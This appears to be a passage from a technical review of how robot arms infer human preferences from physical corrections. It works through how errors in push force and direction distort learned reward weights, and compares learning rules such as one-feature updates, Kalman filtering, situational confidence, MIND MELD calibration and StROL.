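The researchers compared their network with a simpler one that used the same kinds of measurement but no history. When a person wanted to guide the arm along a different line, the average similarity between the estimated and intended directions was 0.64 with the simpler network and 0.89 with theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. This is roughly equivalent to reducing an error of 50 degrees to 27. When the person wanted the robot to switch targets, the F1 score for picking the right target out of two rose from 0.78 to 0.92. The researchers did not report this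 comparison for the five instructions, so it is unclear how much history helps to tell "slow down" from "stop".

TATIC also describes each force relative to the robot's direction of travel, so a push from the side looks the same whichever way the robot is heading. When the researchers rearranged the workspace, its F1 score for the five instructions was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a version that used fixed room coordinates.

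Sorting pushes into a few instructions should make small errors in force less important. A push of 8 newtons and one of 12 might both mean "slow down", while Bajcsy and colleagues' rule would change the weights by a different amount for each. But the robot still has to estimate how much to slow down or how far to move. And if it picks the wrong instruction, the mistake can be larger. For example, if it confuses "guide" with "yield", it enlarges its safety margin when the person only wanted it to take a different path.

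The fixed list of five instructions also leaves out preferences such as keeping a cup level. TATIC does not adapt to individual users, and the researchers tested it on new paths but did not report a separate test on new people. The robot might therefore respond differently to someone who stops it with a gentle touch than to someone who shoves it.

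## How errors in force become errors about preferences

Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule treats every push as exact, so a push that is too hard or slightly off course changes the preference weights by the wrong amount. The harm depends on whether the error is in strength or direction, whether it repeats across pushes, and whether the person can see the result and push again.

### Errors in a single push

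In the earlier cup example, an error-free press of 10 newtons raised the weight for carrying the cup near the table from 0 to 0.20, and the new path ran about 10 centimetres lower on average. Suppose the robot also has a feature for being near the person, with an initial weight of 0. The two features are equally scaled, so a newton towards the person changes the second feature as much as a newton downwards changes the first. All the figures are illustrative.

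If the person presses 20% too hard, the weight rises by 0.24 instead of 0.20, and the new path runs about 12 centimetres lower. If they also press for 20% too long, the two errors multiply and the weight rises by about 0.29.

If someone makes every push 20% too strong, every learned weight comes out 20% too large. The weights for the table and the person still have the correct ratio to each other, but both are too large relative to the weight for keeping the path short, which the designers set and the pushes don't change.

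Overshoot distorts the ratio between the learned weights if it depends on the force. When people reproduce a force, they tend to overshoot weak forces more than strong ones. Suppose someone means to press with 10 newtons for the feature they care about most and 5 newtons for one that matters half as much, but presses with 10 and 6.5. The robot will infer that the second feature matters about two-thirds as much as the first.

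An error in direction creates a preference that the person does not have. If the person presses with exactly 10 newtons but 15 degrees towards themselves, the two weights rise by

$0.20 \times \cos 15^\circ \approx 0.193 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.20 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 0.052$

The weight for the table is less than 4% too low, which hardly matters. But the robot now also has a weight of 0.052 for being near the person, and its new path brings the cup about 2.6 centimetres closer to them.

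### Repeating the push

Now suppose the person pushes ten times with the same intention, and the robot does not replan until after the last push. Ten full-sized updates would make the robot plan to move the cup through the table, so the learning rate $\alpha$ is a tenth of its earlier value.

If every push is 15 degrees off in the same direction, the wanted weight ends up at 0.193 and the unwanted one at 0.052, or 27% of the wanted weight, the same as after the single large step. If the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, some pushes lean towards the person and others away. The wanted weight is again about 0.193, but the unwanted one is typically only about 0.016, in either direction. That is about 8% of the wanted weight and moves the cup by less than a centimetre.

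| Number of pushes | Unwanted weight as a share of the wanted one: constant 15-degree error | Typical share: random errors with a 15-degree spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 27% | 8% |
| 100 | 27% | 3% |

Repetition therefore removes noise but not bias. After a single push, the two do about equal harm.

The rule also adds up changes instead of averaging them. If the learning rate stays the same, the unwanted weight from random errors roughly triples between the first push and the tenth, although it shrinks relative to the wanted weight, which grows tenfold. More pushes can therefore strengthen a preference the person never meant to express, even if the errors are purely random.

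### Strong feelings and strong arms

Even a push without any error can mislead the robot, because the same force can have different causes. The reward formula that Losey and colleagues use assumes that people weigh the benefit of a push against its effort. If each newton improves the feature by $g$, a person with preference weight $\theta$ gains $\theta g u$ from a push of strength $u$ and pays $\lambda u^2$ in effort. The best push is then

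$u = \dfrac{g\,\theta}{2\lambda}$

The force depends only on the ratio of $\theta$ to $\lambda$. Two people will press equally hard if one cares twice as much about the cup's height as the other but also minds effort twice as much. To tell them apart, the robot would need to know how much each person minds effort. But the simplified formula drops the effort term, so the robot converts force into a preference weight the same way for everyone.

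If effort grows with the square of the share of strength a person uses, someone twice as strong would press four times as hard to express the same preference. The real difference is probably smaller, because people can see the cup and stop pressing when it is low enough. Even so, a robot shared by several people could follow the strongest person's preferences most closely.

### Small preferences, tiredness and caution

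Three people each press the cup down with 5 newtons, and the weight rises by 0.10 each time. One wants the cup only slightly lower. Another wants it much lower but is tired. The third also wants it much lower but is afraid of spilling the coffee, so they press lightly and wait to see what happens.

The robot cannot tell these people apart after one push. If the cautious person pushes again, the weight reaches 0.20, as it should. The tired person may not push again, and then looks the same to the robot as the satisfied person.

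Wang and Fitzgerald make a weaker assumption that would avoid this mistake. They assume only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced. If a light press lowers the cup from 40 centimetres to 35, the person's ideal height is probably closer to 35 than to 40, and therefore below 37.5. This is true of all three people, but it leaves the robot with a wide range of heights to choose from.

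### Features that move together

The robot's joints create another ambiguity, since even a press straight down can tip the cup. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes human corrections as coordinated changes across several joints.

Suppose each press that raises the "near the table" feature by 0.10 also lowers a "keep the cup upright" feature by 0.04. With the original learning rate of 2, the table weight rises by 0.20 and the upright weight falls by 0.08. The robot concludes that the person cares less about spilling the coffee, although they pressed in exactly the right direction. Because the arm links the two features the same way each time, the error acts like a bias, and more presses will not remove it.

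Real users have this problem. In a second study by Losey and colleagues, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high and, in one task, also at the wrong angle. The researchers compared the usual rule, which updates every weight, with one that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. With the usual rule, people's pushes changed the weights for height and angle in the wrong direction significantly more often. They also more often reported having to undo something the robot had wrongly learned.

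Correcting the robot in different positions might help. If the arm starts from another pose in which pressing down tips the cup the other way, the unwanted changes cancel out. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) offers theoretical support from work on demonstrations. A learner that watches an expert in one environment often cannot tell which of several rewards the expert is pursuing, but two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve this. A person at a table usually sees the arm make much the same movement each time, so the robot may never receive corrections from a sufficiently different position.

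*When, Where, and What to Correct* instead uses people's corrections to decide which combinations of joint movements the robot should try. The robot then finds the best movement using a reward for completing the task. This works if success can be measured, but the robot can't measure whether someone likes their cup carried low.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The update rule depends on a model in which people push in the right direction and with a force that matches their preference. No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how quickly the robot's estimates get worse as the model becomes less accurate.

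Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that a model of human behavior can be almost perfect and still produce a very large error about what people want. Suppose people who want the cup high sometimes press it down with almost exactly 9.137 newtons. A model without this habit would still describe them nearly perfectly, because the habit is so specific. But a robot using that model would infer from that force that the person wanted the cup low. Hong and colleagues showed that it is always possible to construct such a habit when actions are continuous, as forces are. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the habit has to match exactly the actions that the robot observes.

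Their encouraging result limits the average error:

$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \dfrac{2}{c}\, D$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the robot's estimate of the weights and $\theta^*$ is their true value. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, applied here to the person's actual behaviour and the model of it. The number $c$ is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the weights. A better model of people therefore lowers the limit on the error.

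The result requires behaviour to change smoothly with preferences. If a light press becomes less likely as someone cares more about the cup's height, it must not become more likely again as they care even more. Ordinary overshooting meets this condition. If a person's force follows a bell curve centred on a level proportional to their preference weight, the error equals the limit, so when someone presses 20% harder than the model predicts, the robot infers a weight that is 20% too high.

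Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on a computer game in which players try to land a spacecraft on a pad and the learner infers the pad's location from how they fly. Many of the ten players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that modeled them as good pilots could easily mistake the crash site for the target, much as a robot might mistake a push that falls short for a request for a small change. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. However, they had built the accurate model from the same players' flights, and a robot in someone's home would not have such a model.

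#### Errors that help if the robot knows about them

Human errors can also help a learner infer preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a learner could infer what they wanted. In one test, a simulated driver had one of four possible sets of preferences. When the driver planned far ahead, they merged between two other cars in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the learner gained almost no information. When the driver planned only a short distance ahead, one who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The learner then gained about half the information it needed to identify the preferences, as long as it knew the driver was short-sighted.

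Overshooting could similarly help a robot tell mild preferences from strong ones, but it probably won't in practice, because the variation in people's force grows with the force itself. Suppose that mild and strong preferences normally produce pushes of 5 and 10 newtons, with random variation of 1 newton. If a person overshoots by half, the pushes become 7.5 and 15 newtons, which would be easier to distinguish if the variation stayed at 1 newton. If the variation also grows by half, to 1.5 newtons, the pushes are no easier to distinguish than before.

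Chan and colleagues also found that when the learner treated biased people as merely inconsistent, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it knew the type of bias but not its exact size. For a robot, this suggests that knowing that a user pulls towards their body matters more than knowing whether they do so by 10 degrees or 15.

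#### Adjusting how much the robot trusts people

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann-rational model and adjust $\beta$, the coefficient that represents how rational the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked people to pursue goals the learner already knew, then found the value of $\beta$ that best explained their choices.

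They found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Under the person's true preferences, the model gives a choice that is one unit of reward worse than the best one a probability of at most $e^{-\beta}$. This limit is 37% for a $\beta$ of 1, 5% for a $\beta$ of 3 and less than 0.01% for a $\beta$ of 10. A robot that assumes people are very rational could therefore almost rule out the person's true preferences after one clumsy push. If $\beta$ is too low, the robot only learns more cautiously.

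In simulations, fitting $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. In a test with seven people, fitting $\beta$ helped when they had to demonstrate a route with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only had to choose the better of two routes, a task in which they made few mistakes. The researchers did not test pushes.

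In Bajcsy and colleagues' rule, changing $\beta$ changes the size of every step. This could compensate for a person who always pushes too hard, but not for one who pushes in the wrong direction. If the robot halves $\beta$ in the earlier example, the two weights become 0.097 and 0.026, and the unwanted weight is still 27% of the wanted one.

More data does not solve the problem either. Villin and colleagues found that when a learner assumes the wrong level of randomness in an expert's behaviour, part of the resulting error remains no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. Similarly, a hundred pushes with the same bias do not remove that bias.

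#### People who change, and features the robot lacks

A model can also become wrong over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume the person's behaviour stays fixed. Fatigue can break this assumption, so a model that fits a user's pushes in the morning may not fit them in the evening.

Sometimes the error arises because the robot lacks a feature the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* considers a person who wants the cup close to the table when the robot has no feature for that distance. The robot may attribute the person's push to some other feature, or mistake it for a slightly noisy version of a correction its features can explain. It might take many more pushes to show that none of its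 features can explain them all.

### Pushing again until it looks right

The strongest reason to worry less about these errors is that people watch the robot. The studies of wrong models measured what the learner inferred from a set of human choices. The people, real or simulated, could not see the result and correct it, but someone who pushes a robot arm usually can.

Suppose the robot replans after every push, and the person aims each new push at whatever error remains. If they always push $k$ times as hard as they should, the error after each push is

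$e_{\text{new}} = (1-k)\,e_{\text{old}}$

With a 20% overshoot, $k$ is 1.2. If the person wants the cup 10 centimetres lower, their first push lowers it by 12. They then try to raise it by 2 centimetres but raise it by 2.4, which leaves it 0.4 centimetres too high. Repeated pushes also reduce errors in direction. If every push is off by an angle $\varphi$, the error left after each push is $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ times the previous one, or 0.26 times for 15 degrees.

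| Constant error in every push | Error left after 1 push | After 2 pushes | After 3 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too hard | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% too light | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 15 degrees off course | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% too hard and 15 degrees off course | 35% | 12% | 4% |

A bias that would remain after a hundred identical pushes almost disappears after three if the person can see the effect of each one, even if they do not know they have a bias. Random errors also shrink, because each push is gentler than the last and gentler pushes vary less in absolute terms. The update rule suits fixing errors this way because a push in the opposite direction subtracts what an earlier one added.

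The process can tolerate large errors. In this simple model, it fails only if people push more than twice as hard as they should or more than 60 degrees away from the correct direction.

Repair takes extra effort, however. When Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the robot towards their body, the person had to correct it during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, but only 3.56 if it updated just the weight of the feature that had changed most. By this comparison, about a third of the corrections in the first case were needed to undo things the robot should not have learned.

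Delays make a mistaken correction harder to repair. If a one-second press produces the right change but the person takes an extra quarter of a second to notice and let go, the change will be 25% too large. When they push back, they will probably let go late again. A robot that pauses before showing its new path could therefore cause the overshooting that the person has to repair.

### Mistakes that people do not repair

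People stop pushing when the robot's motion looks good enough, which may be before its weights are right. In the example with the 15-degree error, the first push brought the cup 2.6 centimetres closer to the person than they wanted. If they don't notice such a small change, or don't mind it, they have no reason to push again, and the robot keeps the unwanted weight of 0.052.

Losey and colleagues' study of 12 people suggests that this happens. In the task where the cup's height and angle were both wrong, the robot's final weights were further from the correct ones when it updated all of them at once than when it updated one at a time. Across the two tasks, however, the researchers found no significant overall difference in how good the arm's paths were, or in how long and how hard people pushed. The comparison is not conclusive, because the effect on the paths differed between the tasks,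 but people seem to have been able to get an acceptable movement from a robot that had learned partly wrong weights.

The misunderstanding may only become visible in another task, because mistaken weights carry over to new settings. Suppose the robot later has to choose between two routes around a pillar. The route further from the person scores 0.02 better on everything else, but the nearer one scores 0.5 higher on "near the person". With a weight of 0.052 on that feature, the nearer route's advantage is worth 0.026, so the robot takes it and the arm goes around the wrong side of the pillar. In the earlier task, the same mistake moved the cup by less than 3 centimetres.

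Hong and colleagues make the same point more generally. Some environments greatly amplify small errors in what a robot has learned, so a limit on the error in the weights does not limit how badly the robot can behave somewhere new. The person may not connect the new behaviour with a push they made days earlier. They can push the robot away, but only after it has passed too close.

Errors that appear late in a movement are also hard to repair. If someone needs about three seconds to notice a problem, push and watch the result, they can make about five corrections during a 15-second movement. If the cup starts to tip only in the last two seconds, they may not have time for even one. They might get another chance the next time the robot carries a cup, unless this one has already spilled.

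People can't correct mistakes they don't see. The gripper may hide the tilt of the cup, or the person may have turned back to their work. If a robot clears the table after everyone has gone home and treats the absence of a push as approval, it will become more confident in whatever it wrongly learned during the day.

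## Learning rules that discount doubtful corrections

People can undo a robot's mistaken inferences only if they notice them, so researchers have looked for ways to make the robot learn less from doubtful pushes. Since the robot doesn't know what the person wanted, each method relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes, and it can do harm when that assumption is wrong.

### Was it a correction at all?

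The simplest check is a force threshold, like the one in Song and colleagues' planner, below which the robot ignores any contact.

A higher force threshold filters out more unintended contacts but also more real corrections. Suppose light corrections average 4 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, and unintended forces from a hand resting on the arm average 1.5 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.75. If both are normally distributed and there are ten unintended contacts for every correction, the error rates are as follows.

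| Threshold (newtons) | Unintended contacts accepted | Corrections missed | Share of accepted contacts that are unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 50% | 1% |

A threshold can also turn noise into bias, because it removes only the weakest pushes. With a threshold of 3 newtons, the remaining corrections average 4.3 newtons instead of 4, or 3.8 instead of 3 for someone who pushes more gently.

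An accidental knock from an elbow can easily be harder than a gentle correction, so a robot also needs to track how the force changes over time. The force of a knock usually rises and falls within a fraction of a second, while the deliberate pushes that TATIC sorts last at least half a second. A classifier could use this difference to reject knocks, but it would have more trouble recognizing when someone is just leaning on the arm, because a lean can last as long as a correction.

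A brief knock does little harm if the robot updates its weights continuously. A 20-newton knock lasting a twentieth of a second changes the weights a tenth as much as a 10-newton press lasting a second. But the robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* could not replan continuously, so after registering a push it ignored further forces until it had finished replanning. If replanning takes half a second, the knock counts as one update of 20 newtons and the press as two updates of 10, so they change the weights equally.

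The user studies of the learning rules below did not test accidental contact. The experimenters told participants to correct the robot, so the robot could treat every touch as intentional.

### Updating one feature at a time

Someone who presses a cup down may be thinking only about its height, even if the press also tips it. Losey and colleagues therefore tried assuming that a person means to change only one feature at each time step. The robot finds the feature that differs most between the intended trajectory and the planned path:

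$i^* = \arg\max_i \left| \Phi_i(\xi_h^t) - \Phi_i(\xi_r^t) \right|$

It then updates the weight of that feature and leaves the others alone:

$\hat{\theta}_{i^*}^{t+1} = \hat{\theta}_{i^*}^t + \alpha \left( \Phi_{i^*}(\xi_h^t) - \Phi_{i^*}(\xi_r^t) \right)$

In the earlier example, a press that was 15 degrees off course raised the weight for the table by 0.193 and the unwanted weight for being near the person by 0.052. With this rule, the table weight still rises by 0.193, but the unwanted weight stays at zero even if the person makes the same error every time.

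If the push is more than 45 degrees off, however, the robot updates only the wrong weight. Which weight it updates also depends on how the designers scale the features. If they had made "near the person" four times as sensitive, the robot would have updated that feature's weight after an error of only 15 degrees.

Losey and colleagues first derived a more careful test, in which the robot works out how changing each weight would alter the features of its best path, then chooses the weight whose effects best match the push. One weight can affect several features. For example, a path that stays near the table may also be longer. Calculating these effects was too slow for a moving arm, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

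In their simulation, the two rules performed identically when the person's pushes were perfect. The reduction mentioned earlier, from 5.24 to 3.56 time steps of correction, appeared only when the pushes were noisy and biased towards the person's body.

Results with 12 real people were more mixed and depended on whether they had to correct only the cup's height or also its angle.

| One-feature rule compared with updating every weight | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
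|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Height of the cup on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Angle of the cup on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Force and interaction time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The one-feature rule preserved the cup's angle when it was already right, but the robot learned the correct height less well. This may be because some presses tipped the cup more than they lowered it. In those moments, the robot would have updated the weight for the angle and learned nothing about the height.

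Participants thought the one-feature robot was better at learning what they meant, but they did not feel more successful at teaching it. The experimenters had told them how each rule worked, so they may have adapted their pushes to the rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule might try to fix the height and angle with a single push, but the robot would learn about only one of them at each time step.

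### Keeping track of uncertainty

Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter gives a correction less weight the more the robot has already learned. It assumes that people's preferences stay nearly constant, that they are trying to show the robot the best path, and that their errors are random and average to zero.

For a single weight, the gain that replaces the fixed learning rate is

$K = \dfrac{H(P + M)}{H^2 (P + M) + N}$

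Here $P$ is the variance of the robot's estimate and $N$ is the variance of the noise it expects in corrections. $M$ allows for small changes in the person's preferences between corrections, and $H$ is how much the feature changes on the best path when its weight changes. After each correction, the variance of the estimate becomes

$P_{\text{new}} = (1 - KH)(P + M)$

If $H$ is 1, $M$ is 0, $N$ is 0.04 and $P$ starts at 1, the gain is 0.96 for the first correction, 0.49 for the second and 0.09 for the eleventh, so each correction has less influence than the one before. If a laptop is so far from the robot's path that small corrections do not affect the laptop feature, $H$ is 0. The robot then learns nothing about the laptop and becomes no more certain about it.

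Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation. A robot carried coffee in 48 arrangements of its starting point, a laptop and a table, and the simulated person had a preference about each object. The filter learned the preferences faster than the usual update rule, even though the researchers had set the usual rule's learning rate to match the filter's average gain. The advantage therefore probably came from the filter adjusting its rate to each feature and arrangement.

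The researchers also concluded that the filter works when people's corrections are biased, but their simulated person always moved the worst point on the path towards where it should have been. These corrections violated the filter's assumptions about noise, yet each one still improved the path. The test therefore does not show what happens when someone always presses too hard or pulls the robot towards their body.

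The formulas suggest that the robot would become confidently wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate starts at 0 and the correct weight is 1, but each correction points to 1.3. The results below use the same values for $P$, $M$, $N$ and $H$ as before.

| Corrections | Estimated weight | Standard deviation the robot calculates | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
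| 10 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 0.02 | 15 |

The robot's uncertainty shrinks as it receives more corrections, whether or not they agree. Contradictory corrections would have produced the same standard deviations in this table. Losey and O'Malley use this property to let the robot calculate in advance how much a correction would reduce its uncertainty, so it can choose the situation that would teach it the most.

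Growing confidence also makes mistakes harder to repair. If the person notices the error after ten corrections and starts pushing the other way, the next push moves the weight only 9% of the way to the value it indicates.

Allowing for changes in the person's preferences helps with this. If $M$ is 0.01 instead of 0, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.12 and the gain at about 0.39, so the robot can still respond to new pushes. But the estimate still settles at 1.3 if the bias continues. If a tired person pushes more and more gently, the robot will also treat their fatigue as a change in preference.

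### Can any known feature explain the push?

A robot can check whether a particular push makes sense, rather than asking how noisy people usually are. Andreea Bobu and colleagues do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by estimating what they call situational confidence. They assume that people don't waste effort, so if someone pushes much harder than the changes the robot can recognise would require, they may want something the robot has no feature for.

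The robot finds the gentlest push, $u_h^*$, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the real push, $u_h$. It then estimates

$\hat{\beta} = \dfrac{k}{2\lambda \left( \lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^* \rVert^2 \right)}$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much the person minds effort. The more effort the known features leave unexplained, the lower the confidence.

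Suppose the only feature is height above the table, and a person presses down with 10 newtons while pulling sideways with 3. Pressing straight down with 10 newtons would have changed the height by the same amount, so the unexplained part of the squared force is $109 - 100 = 9$. If the person instead pulls sideways with 10 newtons and presses down with 3, the unexplained part is $109 - 9 = 100$, and the confidence is 11 times lower.

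Bobu and colleagues used recorded corrections to learn which confidence values are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses these to estimate the probability $p$ that its features explain the push, and scales the usual update accordingly:

$\hat{\theta}^{t+1} = \hat{\theta}^t + \alpha\, p \left( \Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t) \right)$

A push that would have raised a weight by 0.20 raises it by 0.18 if $p$ is 0.9, but by only 0.02 if $p$ is 0.1.

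People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates its confidence separately for each one. This could reduce the effect of misdirected pushes even when no feature is missing. If a 10-newton push is 15 degrees off, the table feature leaves 6.7 units of squared force unexplained, while the "near the person" feature leaves 93.3. The robot would trust the push much more as evidence about the table than about nearness to the person.

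The method cannot detect when a push in the right direction is too hard. A straight press of 15 newtons is the most efficient way to lower the cup as far as that force lowers it, so the robot trusts the press completely, even if the person meant to use 10. If the direction is slightly off, pushing harder reduces the robot's confidence. Doubling the force at the same angle quadruples the unexplained part if the features change in proportion to force. The robot might then trust a strong person less than a weak one who makes the same error in direction.

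The researchers first recorded single corrections from 12 people while the robot followed a fixed path. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting. When the robot lacked that feature, the corrections still changed the features it did have, so a robot without this check would have learned something wrong.

Twelve people then corrected a learning robot in four tasks, which varied whether the cup was too high or at the wrong angle and whether the robot had a feature for that problem. When the feature was missing, situational confidence led to significantly better paths and less wandering in the weights. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with situational confidence.

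These results depend partly on calibration. The recorded corrections involved some of the same features as the later tasks, and the researchers warn that performance can suffer without such data. When a push is hard to explain, the method also can't distinguish a missing feature from an unusual way of pushing.

Tests with full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm through the whole task, revealed other weaknesses. In one test, participants had to keep a cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for this. Some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. In another test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's formula favored a path that dropped straight to the tabletop, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot interpreted these natural movements as clumsy, although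 it found the right preference after combining all 12 demonstrations.

Discounting an unexplained push limits the damage but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2025), Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues addressed a related problem, that people find it hard to specify their needs in advance. They proposed that a robot learn new features from people's interventions.

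### Learning a person's habits

None of the rules so far learns how a particular person tends to err. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a calibration test whose right answers they already knew. They used a driving simulator, so their results concern turning a steering wheel, not pushing a robot.

Participants watched 16 pre-recorded drives, four of them for practice, and turned the wheel to show what the car should have done. A planning program calculated the right wheel angle for each moment. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict how far a person's wheel angle at a given moment would be from the right one. The network used the person's corrections from shortly before and after that moment and a set of numbers representing their habits.

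The researchers trained the network on 76 people. For each of 42 new people, they kept the network fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represented the person's habits. This improved the new people's corrections in the calibration test by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the people in the training data. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reported a 63% improvement in an earlier pilot, but only for the 34 people the network had trained on.

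The 42 new people then taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. When the researchers adjusted the corrections for each person's habits, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as when it learned from unadjusted corrections, and 2.6 times as often as when it learned from complete demonstrations. The advantage over unadjusted corrections was larger for people who reacted later (a correlation of 0.36). The researchers had also expected a larger advantage for people who turned the wheel too far, but they reported a link only for timing.

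Calibration could work for pushes too if people's errors are consistent. Suppose someone presses 30% too hard on average, with random variation of 11% between pushes. Ten calibration pushes would measure their average force to within about 3.5%, so dividing the force of later pushes by 1.3 would remove most of the bias.

Laboratory evidence suggests that one correction factor would not be enough. People overshoot weak forces and undershoot strong ones, and their errors in direction depend on where they are pushing and how stiff their arm is. Schrum and colleagues assumed that each person's habits stay the same across tasks, but they expect this assumption to fail over longer periods. A robot calibrated on a rested person might misinterpret the same person's corrections when they are tired.

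Their network also uses corrections made shortly after the moment it is adjusting. This was fine for a car that learned between drives, but a robot that replans during a push would have to wait for those later corrections or do without them.

A calibration test also needs a goal that both the person and the robot know. The robot could show someone the right height for a cup and measure how hard they push to get it there. But people may push differently when following instructions than when expressing their own preferences.

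A robot that has learned a person's habits could also help the person change them. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot learns how someone's demonstrations fall short and teaches that person to give better ones.

### Training the update rule itself

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) changed the update rule so that a wider range of pushes would lead to the right weights. They were concerned about people who overcorrect, because if someone pushes the arm too far from a pitcher and then too far back, the robot may keep swinging between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

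They began by working out when an update helps. If $e$ is the difference between the true weights and the current estimate, and $\alpha \tilde{g}$ is the change the robot makes, the estimate gets closer to the truth whenever

$\alpha^2 \lVert \tilde{g} \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(e \cdot \tilde{g}) < 0$

The step must point roughly the right way and not be too long. As in the earlier model of repeated pushes, a step in exactly the right direction can be up to twice as long as the remaining error, and a step as long as the error can be up to 60 degrees off course. A step half that long can be up to about 75 degrees off, so a robot can tolerate less accurate pushes by learning more slowly, but people have to push more often.

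StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) keeps the original update and adds a correction term from a neural network. This term can't be larger than the original update, so it can cancel the update, double it or turn it by up to 90 degrees, but not reverse it.

The researchers trained the network before anyone touched the robot. They simulated people with different preferences, calculated the action that would best teach each preference, and added random errors. For the robot arm, the standard deviation of these errors was 25% of the largest possible action. The network then learned to make the left-hand side of the formula as negative as possible on average.

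To do this, the designers had to tell the robot which preferences were likely. Suppose they specify that many people want a cup carried low and hardly anyone wants it close to their body. If someone presses down but also pulls slightly towards themselves, the learning rule can shift the robot's update back towards "low". But someone who wants the cup close may have to pull harder or more often before the robot learns this.

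In a simulation with 100 people correcting a robot arm, StROL produced better paths than the usual update rule, the one-feature rule and situational confidence. It kept this advantage when people's errors were larger than in training, but it was no better than the other three when people's preferences differed from those the designers had expected.

Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a cup in three tasks. Compared with the one-feature rule and situational confidence, StROL left them with less correcting to do and better final paths, and they found teaching more intuitive. With the other two rules, some people spent a long time pushing and still got a poor path, and others gave up after a few pushes.

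StROL had an advantage in the comparison, because its designers had included two of the three tasks among the likely preferences and the other rules lacked this information. The third task was not among them, but the main results average over all three, so they don't show how well StROL handles an unexpected preference. Mehta and colleagues say StROL also outperformed the other rules when it had an accurate model of people's errors but no information about their likely preferences. They did not test this with real people.

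The real participants may also have made errors that the network had not trained on, since the simulated people used for training made random errors but had no consistent bias. Designers could add a bias to the simulation, but they would need to know which bias real people have. They also have to decide how strong the correction term should be. If it is too strong, people can't teach the robot an unusual preference, and if it is too weak, it makes little difference. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the robot could adjust the strength by estimating how good a teacher each person is.

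## Robot behaviour and displays that make corrections clearer

A learning rule can only work with the pushes it receives, so designers can also change how the robot behaves to help people push more accurately, or have it record something less prone to error than force. Most of these designs address one or two kinds of error, and few of the tests involved ordinary people pushing a robot that learns their preferences.

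### How firmly the robot should resist

A less stiff robot arm takes less force to move, which matters most to people with weak arms. But Losey and colleagues point out that someone who feels no resistance can't easily tell where the robot plans to go, or whether it needs another correction. Resistance therefore acts as a simple display, because the controller's spring-like pull fades as the robot learns and its planned path moves towards the person's hand.

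People can only use this signal if they can feel it. When the planned path is still 1 centimetre from the hand, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls with 2 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 50 pulls with 0.5. In Rashid and colleagues' experiment, people usually recognised the direction of a 1-newton push when they held the handle lightly, but not when they gripped it tightly. If the same holds during corrections, people would not feel errors of a centimetre with an arm much softer than 100 newtons per metre. Losey and colleagues did not vary the stiffness in their user studies, so the best compromise is unknown.

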